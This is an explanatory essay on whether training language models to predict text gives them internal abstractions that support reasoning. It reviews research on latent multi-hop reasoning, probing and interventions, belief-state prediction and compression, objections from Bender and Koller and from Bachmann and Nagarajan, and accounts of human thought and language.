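# Whether training on language gives language models internal abstractions that support reasoning

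## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text, adjusting it to give higher probabilities to the words that actually came next. These models can answer questions, write software and solve mathematical problems, but researchers disagree about how they do this. Some think the models have absorbed a vast number of associations between words. Others think that learning to predict text has given the models internal representations of objects, quantities and intermediate conclusions, which they use to reach their answers.

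The two views differ on how a model would get from "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" to the correct continuation, "8". It could do so by association, if "webs", "legs" and "eight" appear together often enough in the training text. Or it could first work out that the animal is a spider and then retrieve the number of legs a spider has. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so the text alone doesn't show which route the model took.

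Researchers call this a two-hop question because it joins two facts, and they call the unstated link (here, the spider) the bridge entity. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested models on prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. They found strong evidence of a two-step route for certain types of relation, but on average the evidence was substantial only for the first step. Association is a serious rival explanation for correct answers in such tests. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. If her name often appears near "United States" in the training text, a model can answer correctly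 without retrieving the year or the Games. The researchers therefore kept only questions whose opening name and answer, by their estimate, never occur together in the pretraining text.

Even so, a correct answer does not show how the model reached it. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) looked inside Llama 3 (3B), a small open model from Meta, while it answered two-step questions correctly. When the model gave the Spanish for the opposite of an English word, they could detect the English opposite partway through the computation, before the Spanish word, but they found no trace of a film's director when the model gave the director's birth year. Across tasks, accuracy was only weakly related to which of these patterns the model showed.

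Reasoning here means deriving a conclusion through intermediate steps. A model may write these steps out before its answer, which researchers call a chain of thought, or compute them internally, which is called latent reasoning. Neither kind implies that the model has or lacks conscious experience.

### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

Most current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A lookup table then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that has thousands of entries in large models. The model keeps one vector, called the residual stream, at each token position and revises it layer by layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) set out this description, and *Understanding AI from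 the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, follows it.

Each layer does two things. Its attention component moves information between positions. From the vector at a given position the model computes a query, and from the vectors at that position and all earlier ones it computes keys and values. The more closely a key matches the query, the more of the corresponding value attention adds to the vector at the querying position. At the last word of the spider sentence, "is", this is the only way anything about "webs" or "legs" can arrive. The layer's other component is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez and colleagues link MLPs with the retrieval of stored facts, though the division of labour is a rough one. If h stands for the vectors entering a layer, and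 one leaves out a rescaling step, the arithmetic is:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h(next) = h′ + MLP(h′)

Both components add to the vector instead of replacing it, so the residual stream at any depth is the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far. This helps researchers because they can stop the model partway through, read or alter the vector, and then let the remaining layers run as usual.

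After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a fixed matrix, which produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the process again.

So the path from "is" to "8" is one pass through the layers. If the model works out which animal the sentence describes, it has to do so within that pass, early enough for later layers to look up how many legs it has. A chain of thought relaxes this constraint, because once the model has written "spider", the word is part of its input and the next pass can use it.

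### Pretraining and post-training

Before training, the model's parameters (the numbers in its matrices) are random. Pretraining goes through a large body of text and, at each position, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually follows. The usual penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. The penalty is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. Training adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text but not reliably helpful. It may well follow a question with more questions.

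Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on an open family of models, lists the usual stages. Pretraining, a shorter "midtraining" and an extension to longer texts produce the base model. Post-training then consists of supervised finetuning on example responses, preference tuning on comparisons between responses, and reinforcement learning, which rewards whole responses, for instance when a mathematical answer is correct. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 used 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining, 150 billion in midtraining and the extension to longer texts combined, and 45 billion in post-training.

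Post-training thus accounts for less than 1 percent of the tokens. Its effect on the model's internal workings could be larger than that share suggests, because rewarding correct answers differs from penalizing poor predictions and could change how the model uses what it already represents. Most models that people use, and many that researchers examine internally, have been through both pretraining and post-training. An abstraction in such a model may come from predicting text, from post-training, or from post-training building on what the model learned by predicting text. A claim about next-token prediction alone therefore needs evidence from base models or a comparison between training stages.

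### Internal abstractions, and three claims about them

A representation is a pattern of activity inside a model that carries information about something. Many representations are too narrow to matter here, such as one that only registers that the current token is "webs". An internal abstraction is a representation that stays the same across different wordings or instances and that later computation can use. If a model has one for spiders, then "the animal that spins webs" and "the kind of creature Charlotte is in *Charlotte's Web*" should both produce it. Barez and colleagues define a concept in much the same way, as a reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts. They add that a model's concepts need not match any human category. Most researchers look for concepts that people already have words for, so the concepts catalogued so far probably make models look more like us than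 they are.

Abstractions seldom sit in single neurons. One neuron often responds to several concepts that seem unrelated, so researchers look instead for directions in the space of vectors. A direction is a fixed set of weights, one for each entry of the vector. Multiplying each entry by its weight and adding the results gives a number that measures how strongly the concept is present. Adding a positive multiple of the direction to the vector strengthens the concept. This works for a wide range of concepts, but not all. Barez and colleagues cite several studies in which models represent things in ways that no single direction captures.

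Someone who says that a model "represents the spider" while completing the sentence could mean three things, and they differ in strength:

- Presence: the information is there to read. An observer with access to the model's vectors could tell that the animal is a spider and not an ant.
- Use: the output depends on that information. Had the representation been of an ant, the model would have answered "6".
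- Flexible use: the model can apply the same representation to other tasks, including unfamiliar ones, such as giving the number of eyes, saying whether the animal is an insect, or naming the first letter of the word for it.

Studies often find that a model represents something without using it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work in which models correctly retrieved the bridge entity, but their higher layers often failed to use it. A model might also use a representation for only one purpose. For example, it might have a mechanism that passes "spider" to a lookup of leg counts and to nothing else. That would be a real intermediate step and would count as latent reasoning under the definition above, but it would fall well short of what people ordinarily mean by having a concept.

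### Probes and causal interventions

The standard test for whether a model's internal vectors contain a piece of information is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on those vectors while leaving the model unchanged. A linear probe computes Wh + b, where h is the vector and W and b are fitted to labelled examples, and uses the result to make its prediction. If it can correctly predict which animal a sentence is about, for sentences it did not see in training, then the vectors contain that information in an accessible form.

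A successful probe shows that a property can be decoded from a representation, but not that the network uses it. The information may be left over from earlier processing, with no later computation depending on it. The probe may also be detecting something that only correlates with the property. Barez and colleagues give the example of parts of speech, which correlate with word frequency. A complicated probe can also compute the property itself. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, quotes a 2018 warning that such a probe may infer features the network does not use. As a safeguard, Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019 training the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. A large difference suggests that the probe is reading the property from the representation and not just memorising, but it does not show that the network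 uses the property. A failed probe is also weak evidence that the information is absent, because it may be present in a form too complex for that probe to extract.

Evidence of use requires a causal intervention, in which researchers change the internal activity and observe whether the output changes as they predicted. In activation patching they run the model on one input, replace some of its internal activity with activity from another run, and let the computation continue. If M is a measure of the output, such as how far the score for "8" exceeds the score for "6", then the effect of the replaced part is:

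effect = M(normal run) − M(patched run)

Another method removes information instead of replacing it. Researchers take the direction w that a probe has found and subtract from h its component along w, which leaves h − (h·w / w·w) w. If the model then does worse on the task, the removed information probably contributed to its performance. If it does no worse, the result is ambiguous, because the model may encode the same information elsewhere. Removal can also leave some of the target information behind or damage a neighbouring concept.

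A specific change in the answer is much better evidence than a general deterioration, because almost any sufficiently rough interference will stop a model from giving the right answer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) replaced "spider" with "ant" inside an Anthropic model, and its answer changed from "8" to "6", matching the number of legs on each animal. Getting a particular new answer like this takes a more precise intervention. To test flexible use, researchers can make the same replacement across many different questions and check that every answer changes accordingly.

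Probes and interventions work best together. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) combines them in a simple design for questions that chain several facts. The researchers first trained a separate probe for each step to find out whether the model's vectors encoded the entity at that step. They then used pairs of inputs whose entities differed at only one step to measure how much that entity affected the result.

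### Conscious access and experience

People can often report the intermediate steps of their own reasoning, which invites a comparison with consciousness. The word has at least two meanings, which Block (1995) distinguished in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*. Phenomenal consciousness is experience, or what it is like to be in a state such as hearing a noise or feeling a pain. Access consciousness, or conscious access, concerns what a system can do with information. A state is access-conscious if its content is ready for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Block gave speech the least weight of these because he wanted to allow that chimpanzees and other animals without language have access-conscious states.

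His main example was blindsight. People with damage to the primary visual cortex can report seeing nothing in part of their visual field. When an experimenter flashes a line there and asks them to guess whether it is vertical or horizontal, some guess reliably. But they cannot use the information as a premise or act on it unprompted. The claims about models differ in the same way, because information can be present and affect a response without being available for flexible use.

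Block objected to a conclusion many writers had drawn from blindsight, that experience must be what makes information available for reasoning. He argued that these patients lack conscious access as well as, presumably, experience, so the missing access could explain the deficit by itself. To show that access can occur without experience, at least in principle, he imagined a "superblindsight" patient to whom knowledge of the line simply occurs, unprompted and with no visual experience of it, though he knew of no real case. For the reverse, he described someone deep in conversation who suddenly notices a pneumatic drill that has been running for some time. On his account, this person had been experiencing the noise all along without having access to it.

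Because Block defined access by function, experiments can investigate it in a machine. Whether a finding of access would also be evidence about experience depends on a further philosophical premise. Block held that experiential properties are distinct from any functional property. Functionalists disagree, because they hold that mental states consist in the roles they play. Block himself thought that access was the natural choice for anyone trying to reduce experience to something functional. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on this dispute.

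Global workspace theory is an influential account of how conscious access works in the brain. According to the theory, many specialised processes run in parallel and largely in isolation, and most of their activity is not consciously accessible. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared store, the workspace, from which many other processes can read it. The store has limited capacity, so contents compete to enter it, and attention influences which succeed. According to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a neuroscientific version, the global neuronal workspace. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) have since examined its application to an AI system in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary on the work of Gurnee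 and colleagues. The theory has competitors, and it does not obviously carry over to language models. Neuroscientists tie the workspace closely to recurrent activity, in which signals loop back between brain regions, whereas information only moves forward within a single pass through a transformer.

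## What predicting text requires of a predictor

Pretraining rewards a model only for giving high probability to the next token. It doesn't explicitly teach the model about any subject or require it to work through intermediate steps. There is a fairly complete mathematical account of what an ideal predictor would have to compute, but it is harder to say how much of that account applies to a real model.

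### The training loss and compression

The training loss is the average of the penalties, −log p, over all tokens. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, so a token to which the model gave probability 1/2 costs 1 bit and one to which it gave 1/8 costs 3. Over a whole text, the expected total penalty splits into two parts, as Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, set out:

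expected penalty = H(D) + KL(D‖M)

Here D is the true distribution of texts and M is the distribution the model implies. H(D) is the entropy, the uncertainty that even a perfect predictor would have, such as whether a shopping list will continue with "eggs" or "milk". KL(D‖M), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the additional loss from the model's errors, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. Training can reduce only the divergence.

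File compression uses the same arithmetic. A method called arithmetic coding divides the interval from 0 to 1 into slices, one for each possible token, each as wide as the model's probability for that token. It keeps the slice for the actual token, divides that slice in the same way, and continues to the end of the text. The width of the final slice is the product of all the probabilities, and a binary code that identifies a slice of width w needs about −log w bits. Two tokens with probabilities 1/2 and 1/8 leave a slice 1/16 wide, which takes about 4 bits, the sum of their penalties. Anyone with the same model can reverse the steps to recover the text. Mazor and colleagues state that the code is never more than 2 bits longer than the total penalty.

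A lower loss therefore means a shorter file. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used existing models to compress data. Llama 2 (7B) reduced a gigabyte of English Wikipedia to 8.9 percent of its size, compared with 32.3 percent for the common program gzip. Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model trained mainly on text, reduced recorded speech to 16.4 percent, compared with 30.3 percent for FLAC, a format designed for audio. These figures exclude the size of the model. Counting the parameters as part of the compressed file makes Llama 2's output about 14 times as large as the original.

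Many researchers have linked compression with intelligence because a program can only compress data by exploiting regularities in it. But some regularities are as simple as repeated strings of characters. Gzip relies largely on these, and it isn't thought to have concepts. An argument that good prediction requires more than this has to consider where the data come from.

### Why an ideal predictor tracks a hidden state

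Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has claimed that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) call this kind of intuition natural but not formal, and use the theory of optimal prediction to make it precise. They assume the data come from a hidden Markov model, a source with internal states that an observer never sees. The source moves between its states with fixed probabilities, and the current state determines how likely each token is.

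Suppose a source has two hidden states, A and B. At each step it emits a token, x or y, and then switches state with probability 0.1. The probability of x is 0.8 in state A and 0.2 in state B. An observer who starts out considering both states equally likely therefore gives x a probability of 0.5 as the first token.

Now the source emits an x. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it was in state A is 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. The source may have switched since then, so the probability that it is in A for the next token is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The probability of another x is therefore 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644. If a second x arrives, the same calculation, starting from 0.74 instead of 0.5, gives a probability of 0.701 for a third.

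| Tokens so far | Probability of state A for the next token | Probability that the next token is x |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| x | 0.740 | 0.644 |
| x, x | 0.835 | 0.701 |
| y, x | 0.567 | 0.540 |

The last two rows end in the same token but call for different predictions, so the most recent token is not enough. What the predictor needs from the past is the number in the middle column. Shai and colleagues call this probability distribution over hidden states the belief state. In general, if η is the belief written as a row of probabilities, the update after a token x is:

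η′ = ηT / (sum of the entries of ηT)

T is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the source, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. In the example, its rows are (0.72, 0.08) and (0.02, 0.18). Multiplying the starting probabilities (0.5, 0.5) by T gives (0.37, 0.13), and dividing each entry by their sum gives (0.74, 0.26), as before.

Prediction is harder than generation here because the source is always in one of two states, while the predictor's belief about that state can take infinitely many values. A long run of x's moves the belief in A ever closer to 0.872, but no higher, because the source might have just switched. The probability of another x therefore never exceeds 0.723. A predictor has to learn the structure of the source and then estimate the source's current state from each new text. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*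 (2026) divides the second task into computing the belief and converting it into probabilities for the next token.

Text has far more than two hidden states. They include the subject under discussion, the position in a narrated chess game, the value of a variable in a program and the animal in the spider sentence. When such a state affects what is likely to come next, a predictor that ignores it incurs a higher penalty on average.

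### Histories with the same future

When two histories give the same probabilities for everything that might follow, a predictor gains nothing by distinguishing them. *Computational Mechanics*, a mathematical paper on patterns and prediction, calls each group of such histories a causal state. It proves that the causal state predicts the future as well as the complete history does, and that no equally accurate grouping needs less memory.

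*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes a walker that moves around a square grid and must arrive at a given square after a set number of steps, with every path that does so equally likely. The training data list only the moves, as left, right, up or down. Going right and then up takes the walker to the same square as going up and then right, and the probabilities of its later moves are the same in both cases. Predicting those moves therefore requires only the walker's position and the elapsed time, neither of which appears in the data. The combination of position and time comes close to an internal abstraction, because many different histories lead to the same combination.

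The proof doesn't quite show that a predictor must form abstractions, though. An ideal predictor has to distinguish histories with different futures, but it could store a separate entry for every history and predict equally well, because the loss doesn't penalize memory use. Any pressure to merge histories with the same future must come from elsewhere, most plausibly from limited parameters and limited data, since a model that treats two histories alike can apply what it learns from one to the other. Exact equivalence is rare in ordinary text anyway, because a sentence's wording gives hints about style and author, which affect what follows.

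Predicting the next token can also require less information than predicting the whole future. Shai and colleagues use a source that repeatedly emits a 0, a 1 and then a random bit. An observer who has seen only "01" knows that the random bit comes next, while one who has seen only "10" can't tell where the source is in the pattern. In both cases the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But if it is a 0, the token after it must be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. A predictor could discard the difference between the two cases without predicting the next token any worse, provided that it could recover the difference one step later.

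A recurrent network passes a single summary from step to step, so it cannot recover earlier information that the summary leaves out. A transformer can, because attention gives it access to all the earlier tokens. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that next-token training alone gives a transformer no incentive to compress the past into a compact belief at each position, and they add a training objective that provides one. Shai and colleagues nevertheless found such beliefs in small transformers that they trained only to predict the next token.

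### Where real predictors fall short of the ideal

Perfect prediction can require an infeasible amount of computation. Imagine a text that gives the product of two enormous prime numbers and then the primes themselves. The product determines the primes, so an ideal predictor would assign them a probability of 1, but no known method could factor the number in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. A compressor doesn't need to factor it, because it can store the primes and multiply them to recover the product. Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Mazor and colleagues prove more generally that, if they do exist, some sources allow perfect compression even though the excess loss of every efficient predictor grows at least in proportion to the length of the text. The equivalence they prove between prediction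 and compression holds only for compressors that preserve the alphabetical order of their inputs. The slogan that compression is understanding is therefore too imprecise to support an argument about language models by itself.

A more ordinary problem is that a predictor can do nearly as well with shortcuts. For the two-state source, always answering 0.5 gives a loss of 1 bit per token. Tables of probabilities based on the last one, two and three tokens give losses of 0.939, 0.921 and 0.914 bits, and the ideal predictor, with its running belief, gives about 0.910. The three-token table therefore comes within about 0.004 bits of the ideal, although it has only eight entries and no belief that it updates from one token to the next. Real text offers similar shortcuts, such as the association between "webs", "legs" and "eight".

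Learning something rare also barely changes the average loss. Suppose that learning a fact raises the probability of the correct token from 1/64 to 1/2, a reduction in loss of 5 bits, and that the fact matters for one token in 100,000. The average loss then falls by 0.00005 bits per token. Over a pretraining run as long as Olmo 3's, the reduction still adds up to roughly 300 million bits, so a large model may well learn the fact eventually. But two models could have almost the same loss even if only one of them had learned it. Unusual chains of reasoning are also rare, so the average loss over all text is a poor measure of whether a model can carry them out.

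### How training creates features for later tokens

This might suggest that a model will compute only what it needs to predict the next token. In "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word after "webs" is "is", which a model can predict from grammar alone. The identity of the animal matters only for predicting the token after that, "8". Would training ever lead a model to represent the spider when it processes "webs"?

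Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, answer this by following the gradient, the calculation that tells the training software how to change each parameter to reduce the loss. They call a feature useless at a position if an optimal predictor of the very next token could do without it. For any chosen layer and position, they divide the gradient into three parts that together account for all of it:

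- Direct learning comes from the loss on the very next token and passes through the vector at that position.
- Pre-caching comes from the loss on later tokens. Because attention at a later position can read the vector at "webs", an error on "8" can change how the model computes that vector.
- Circuit sharing comes from everything that bypasses the vector. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so a feature that is useful in one place also appears in places where it is not.

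To test each part of the account, the researchers removed pre-caching by blocking the gradient from later losses to earlier activity, and circuit sharing by giving the model separate parameters for the early and late parts of each sequence. In one task, the first half of each sequence was random tokens, and the second half repeated whichever tokens had most often followed the token "A". A two-layer model can solve this if it marks, during the first half, which tokens come just after an "A". Marking them doesn't help it predict the random tokens. Without pre-caching, the models never learned the task.

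Their results for the board game Othello fit the same pattern. They trained a transformer on transcripts of random legal games and compared squares that affected the next legal move with squares that did not. Probes read the relevant squares more accurately, but still read the others better than chance. For the irrelevant squares, the influence of direct learning was indistinguishable from zero, while the other two parts of the gradient had a positive influence. So a model can learn more about the board than the next move requires, though it represents the extra information less reliably.

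In small models trained on children's stories, removing pre-caching raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, but the models learned parts of speech and simple grammar about as well. Training on later tokens seems to matter more for higher-level properties, such as how far along a story is. Rofin and colleagues also removed individual features from Gemma 2 2B, a larger open model from Google, and measured the ratio between each removal's effects on the next token and on later tokens. The features with the highest and lowest ratios were often related to code and formal structure. This evidence is weaker because it comes from the finished model rather than from tracking its training.

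Pre-caching also differs from planning. In Gemma 2, the features that most influenced later tokens contributed less than other features to a simple readout that predicted those tokens. Rofin and colleagues conclude that such readouts work mainly because neighbouring tokens require similar features.

### The objection that text contains form without meaning

The argument so far has assumed that a predictor could recover the hidden causes of text. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on form cannot, even in principle, learn meaning. They define form as the observable side of language, such as the characters in a text, and meaning as the relation between those forms and what a speaker intends to communicate.

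They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, exchange messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which, though it has never seen the islands. It then cuts the cable and replies in place of one of the islanders. It may manage small talk, but when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot work out a useful reply because it does not know what "bear" or "sticks" refer to.

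This objection is partly right, because nothing in a sequence of x's and y's could reveal whether state A in the two-state example is rainy weather or a loaded die. A predictor can learn how hidden states relate to one another and to the tokens, but not what they are outside the data. But reasoning may need only those relations. A model that represents a spider as something that spins webs, has eight legs and is not an insect can draw conclusions from those relations whether or not its word "spider" refers to anything. Bender and Koller's conclusion concerns what a model's representations are about, not whether they exist or whether the model uses them.

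The octopus's failure also depends on how little it has read. Language models train on text that describes bears, sticks and weapons at great length, and the relations between these descriptions reflect many of the relations between the things. Bender and Koller can reply that more text is still only form. The disagreement is then about whether the hidden states that a predictor tracks can include intentions. A writer's intentions help cause what the writer types, so training pushes a predictor to infer them. But inferring an intention from its statistical traces may still fall short of the relation between form and intent that Bender and Koller call meaning, and results about loss can't settle whether it does.

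Their claim is also limited to systems trained only on form. Rewards for correct answers add information about whether a response succeeded, and many current models also train on images. The objection therefore applies most directly to base models trained only on text.

### The objection that correct prefixes teach the wrong lesson

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) argues that training can fail to produce an accurate next-token predictor. Bachmann and Nagarajan grant that such a predictor can represent any distribution over texts, because the chain rule of probability makes the probability of a sequence the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Their argument differs from the familiar criticism that small errors accumulate. With a 1 percent chance of error per token, for example, a 200-token answer has a better than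 86 percent chance of containing at least one error. They think this criticism misses the deeper problem, because a model that makes such errors could still have learned a good plan and merely failed to carry it out.

They identify teacher-forcing as the cause. During training, the model predicts each token of an answer given all the earlier tokens of the correct answer. To show how this can go wrong, they designed a simple puzzle in which several paths lead out from a central point. The model receives the central point, a goal at the end of one path, and a shuffled list of the links, and it must write out the path to the goal. This is easy to do by working backwards from the goal, since each point has only one predecessor.

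Teacher-forcing lets the model predict most of the answer by copying. Given the correct path so far, the model can find the last point in the list of links and copy the point that follows it. Only the first step away from the centre requires knowing where each path ends. Once the model has learned to copy, the loss on later tokens is close to zero and sends back almost no gradient, so the model can't learn to plan from them, even through pre-caching. It must then learn the whole backward search from the first token alone. If each of 5 steps has 10 candidate operations, the model must find the one correct combination out of 100,000, with no credit for getting four steps right.

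The experiments matched this account. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and Mamba, a recurrent design, on up to 200,000 examples until they fitted the training data perfectly. On new puzzles of the same shape, the models found the right path about as often as random guessing would, which is 1 time in d for a puzzle with d paths. When the researchers supplied a randomly chosen first step, most of the models followed that path to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal. According to *Looking beyond the next token* (2025), such a model has never learned to choose the first token, and when it works unaided, its mistakes can cascade from there.

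When Bachmann and Nagarajan had the models write the path backwards, starting from the goal, performance improved greatly, and even models trained from scratch solved the puzzle. This was still next-token prediction with teacher-forcing, so the failure depends on the order in which the answer appears, not on the objective alone. They also tried hiding the correct prefix during training, which forces a model to work out the entire answer from the puzzle. This worked on some of the easier puzzles, but in most cases the models couldn't even fit the training data. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), which re-examines the puzzle, also notes that the method did not work consistently, but accepts the successes as further evidence against teacher-forcing.

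Written reasoning offers another way around the problem. If the intermediate steps come before the answer, each one gives the model something easy to learn, and Bachmann and Nagarajan accept earlier theoretical results to that effect. Textbooks, proofs and worked solutions often have this form, but other writing doesn't. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that a novelist may have to settle on a character's past before writing the conflict that opens the book, and that a model trained on finished novels would learn to improvise a resolution instead of planning one. They say this conjecture would be hard to test. The puzzle does show that a model can fail to learn a simple procedure that it can represent and that would lower its loss.

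### Possibility and pressure

The chain rule guarantees that some next-token predictor could reason through any text, given enough computation. The belief-state argument adds that tracking hidden causes lowers the loss when those causes affect common tokens. Neither argument determines what a given model will learn, because quite different internal arrangements can reach the same loss. In the grid-walker study, transformers and recurrent networks both achieved the best possible loss, and their predictions alone would not have revealed that they worked differently inside. The transformers computed the walker's position as a separate, readable stage before turning it into a prediction, while the recurrent networks tracked the same information without a separate stage for it.

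## Human thought, language and what text records of it

A text predictor might track the hidden causes of a text, including the writer's thoughts. How much it could learn about reasoning this way depends on how much of their reasoning writers put into the text. A textbook on long division sets out every step, but someone who completes the spider sentence writes "8" without mentioning a spider.

### Thoughts that fit into a sentence

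In *The Consciousness Prior*, Yoshua Bengio (2017) proposed that a conscious thought combines only a few concepts, selected from everything the brain represents at that moment. He uses "conscious" in roughly Block's access sense and sets subjective experience aside. In machine learning, a prior is an assumption that steers a system towards some solutions over others. Bengio's prior is that in a good abstract representation, a few elements are enough to make a true or useful statement about the world.

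His design separates a large unconscious state from a small conscious one. At each time t, the system receives an observation s(t) and updates h(t), a representation of everything it currently knows about its situation. An attention mechanism then selects a few elements of h(t) to form the conscious state c(t):

h(t) = F(s(t), h(t−1))

c(t) = C(h(t), c(t−1), z(t))

F and C are neural networks, and z(t) is random noise, which lets the same situation prompt different thoughts. Because c(t) depends on c(t−1), each thought can build on the previous one, and Bengio holds that reasoning is basically a sequence of such steps. Another network turns the current thought into words. A "verifier" checks whether earlier thoughts came true by comparing them with what the system represents later.

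Bengio gives the example of a pile of blocks about to collapse. People can often tell whether the blocks will fall off the table, but not where each one will land, and predicting every pixel of a video of the collapse would be harder still. The thought "they will fall off the table" leaves out almost all the detail but keeps what matters for deciding what to do.

A sentence has the same form, since it too concerns a handful of concepts. Bengio therefore suggested that sentences from a human teacher could help a machine find useful concepts. He left one problem open. Prediction alone cannot teach a system what to pay attention to, he noted, because the system would choose whatever is easiest to predict, however useless. He was not writing about models that learn by predicting text, but they largely avoid this problem because writers have already chosen which few things are worth saying.

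Writing still leaves out much of human thought. Bengio thought that a conscious state is usually richer than the sentence that expresses it, and he mentioned visual imagery, which people struggle to put into words. A sentence also expresses only c(t), not the much larger state from which c(t) was selected or the process that selected it. A chess player may write that she moved her knight because her opponent's queen was exposed, but the reader doesn't learn how she noticed the queen. Text therefore records deliberate steps better than the unconscious work between them, though writers omit many of the deliberate steps too.

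Bengio's paper is a proposal and contains no experiments. He recommended starting with simple tasks that involve no language, so that any concepts the system acquired would have to come from the training method.

### Learning from people or from the world

Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks that language models benefit from work people have already done. His essay *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025) starts from an argument he considers natural. Physicists accept Hooke's law as the right account of a spring because it is simple and predicts well. Similarly, if a simple training method gives a language model abilities like those of the human mind, one might conclude that the mind learns in much the same way.

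Levine suggests instead that language models may have acquired their abilities by copying the function of the human mind from what people write, which he calls an "incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains". This would explain why video models, which also learn by prediction, had not produced comparable results by the time he wrote. A written description of a glass falling from a table may already contain human concepts of gravity and fragility, whereas a video model would have to learn those concepts from footage of the fall.

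If Levine is right, language models do have internal abstractions, and these resemble human ones because the models copied them from people. He doubts that the models have found the learning method by which people acquired those abstractions. On his view, we would expect language models to do well where people have written down their thinking, and less well where the models have to form new concepts from raw experience.

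The gap between text and video may have other causes, though. A video frame contains far more detail than a sentence, and most of it is irrelevant to what happens next. *Position: Video as the New Language for Real-World Decision Making* (Yang, Walker and colleagues, 2024) treats video's smaller impact as a missed opportunity and points out that video captures physical information that is hard to put into words.

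Another challenge comes from a hypothesis also named after Plato, for his allegory of prisoners who know the world only by the shadows on their cave wall. According to Quanta Magazine, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology claims that very different models, including models of text and of images, are converging on a shared representation of the world behind their data. If a model trained on images arrives at the same representation as a model trained on text, then a model can reach that representation without copying human minds.

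The evidence for this convergence looks weaker at a finer scale. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) examines a common test of whether two models treat the same items in a collection as most similar. In a small collection, a text model and an image model may produce the same matches simply because there are few plausible choices. In a larger one, the image model may match a photograph of a car with one of another car taken from the same angle, while the text model matches the car's caption with one about the same make in a different position. So the two kinds of model may share broad categories but organise the details differently. This is compatible with Levine's account but doesn't confirm it, because the difference could also arise from captions and photographs preserving different facts about a car.

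### People who reason without language

Bengio and Levine both treat language as an expression of thought. Some philosophers and linguists have gone further, holding that people think in language, in which case a system that mastered language would have mastered at least part of thinking. In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024), Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson argue against this view using evidence from brain imaging and people with brain damage.

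The imaging studies begin by locating each participant's language network, a set of connected areas in the left hemisphere. Participants read or listen to sentences in a scanner, and researchers look for areas that respond more strongly to the sentences than to a control that resembles them, such as a list of invented words like "blunker". A stronger response to sentences than to lists of unconnected words suggests that an area combines words, and a stronger response to real words than to invented ones suggests that it retrieves word meanings. The whole network shows both patterns. It responds to speech, writing and signing, and is active when people produce language as well as when they understand it.

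Researchers then measure the same areas while people do other kinds of thinking. Fedorenko and colleagues report that the language network shows little activity during arithmetic, formal logic, working memory tests, reading computer code and thinking about other people's beliefs. Mathematics, logic and unfamiliar problems instead activate the "multiple demand network", and reasoning about what others think activates the "theory of mind network". Parts of these networks lie very close to the language areas, so researchers could easily confuse them if they don't locate each one separately.

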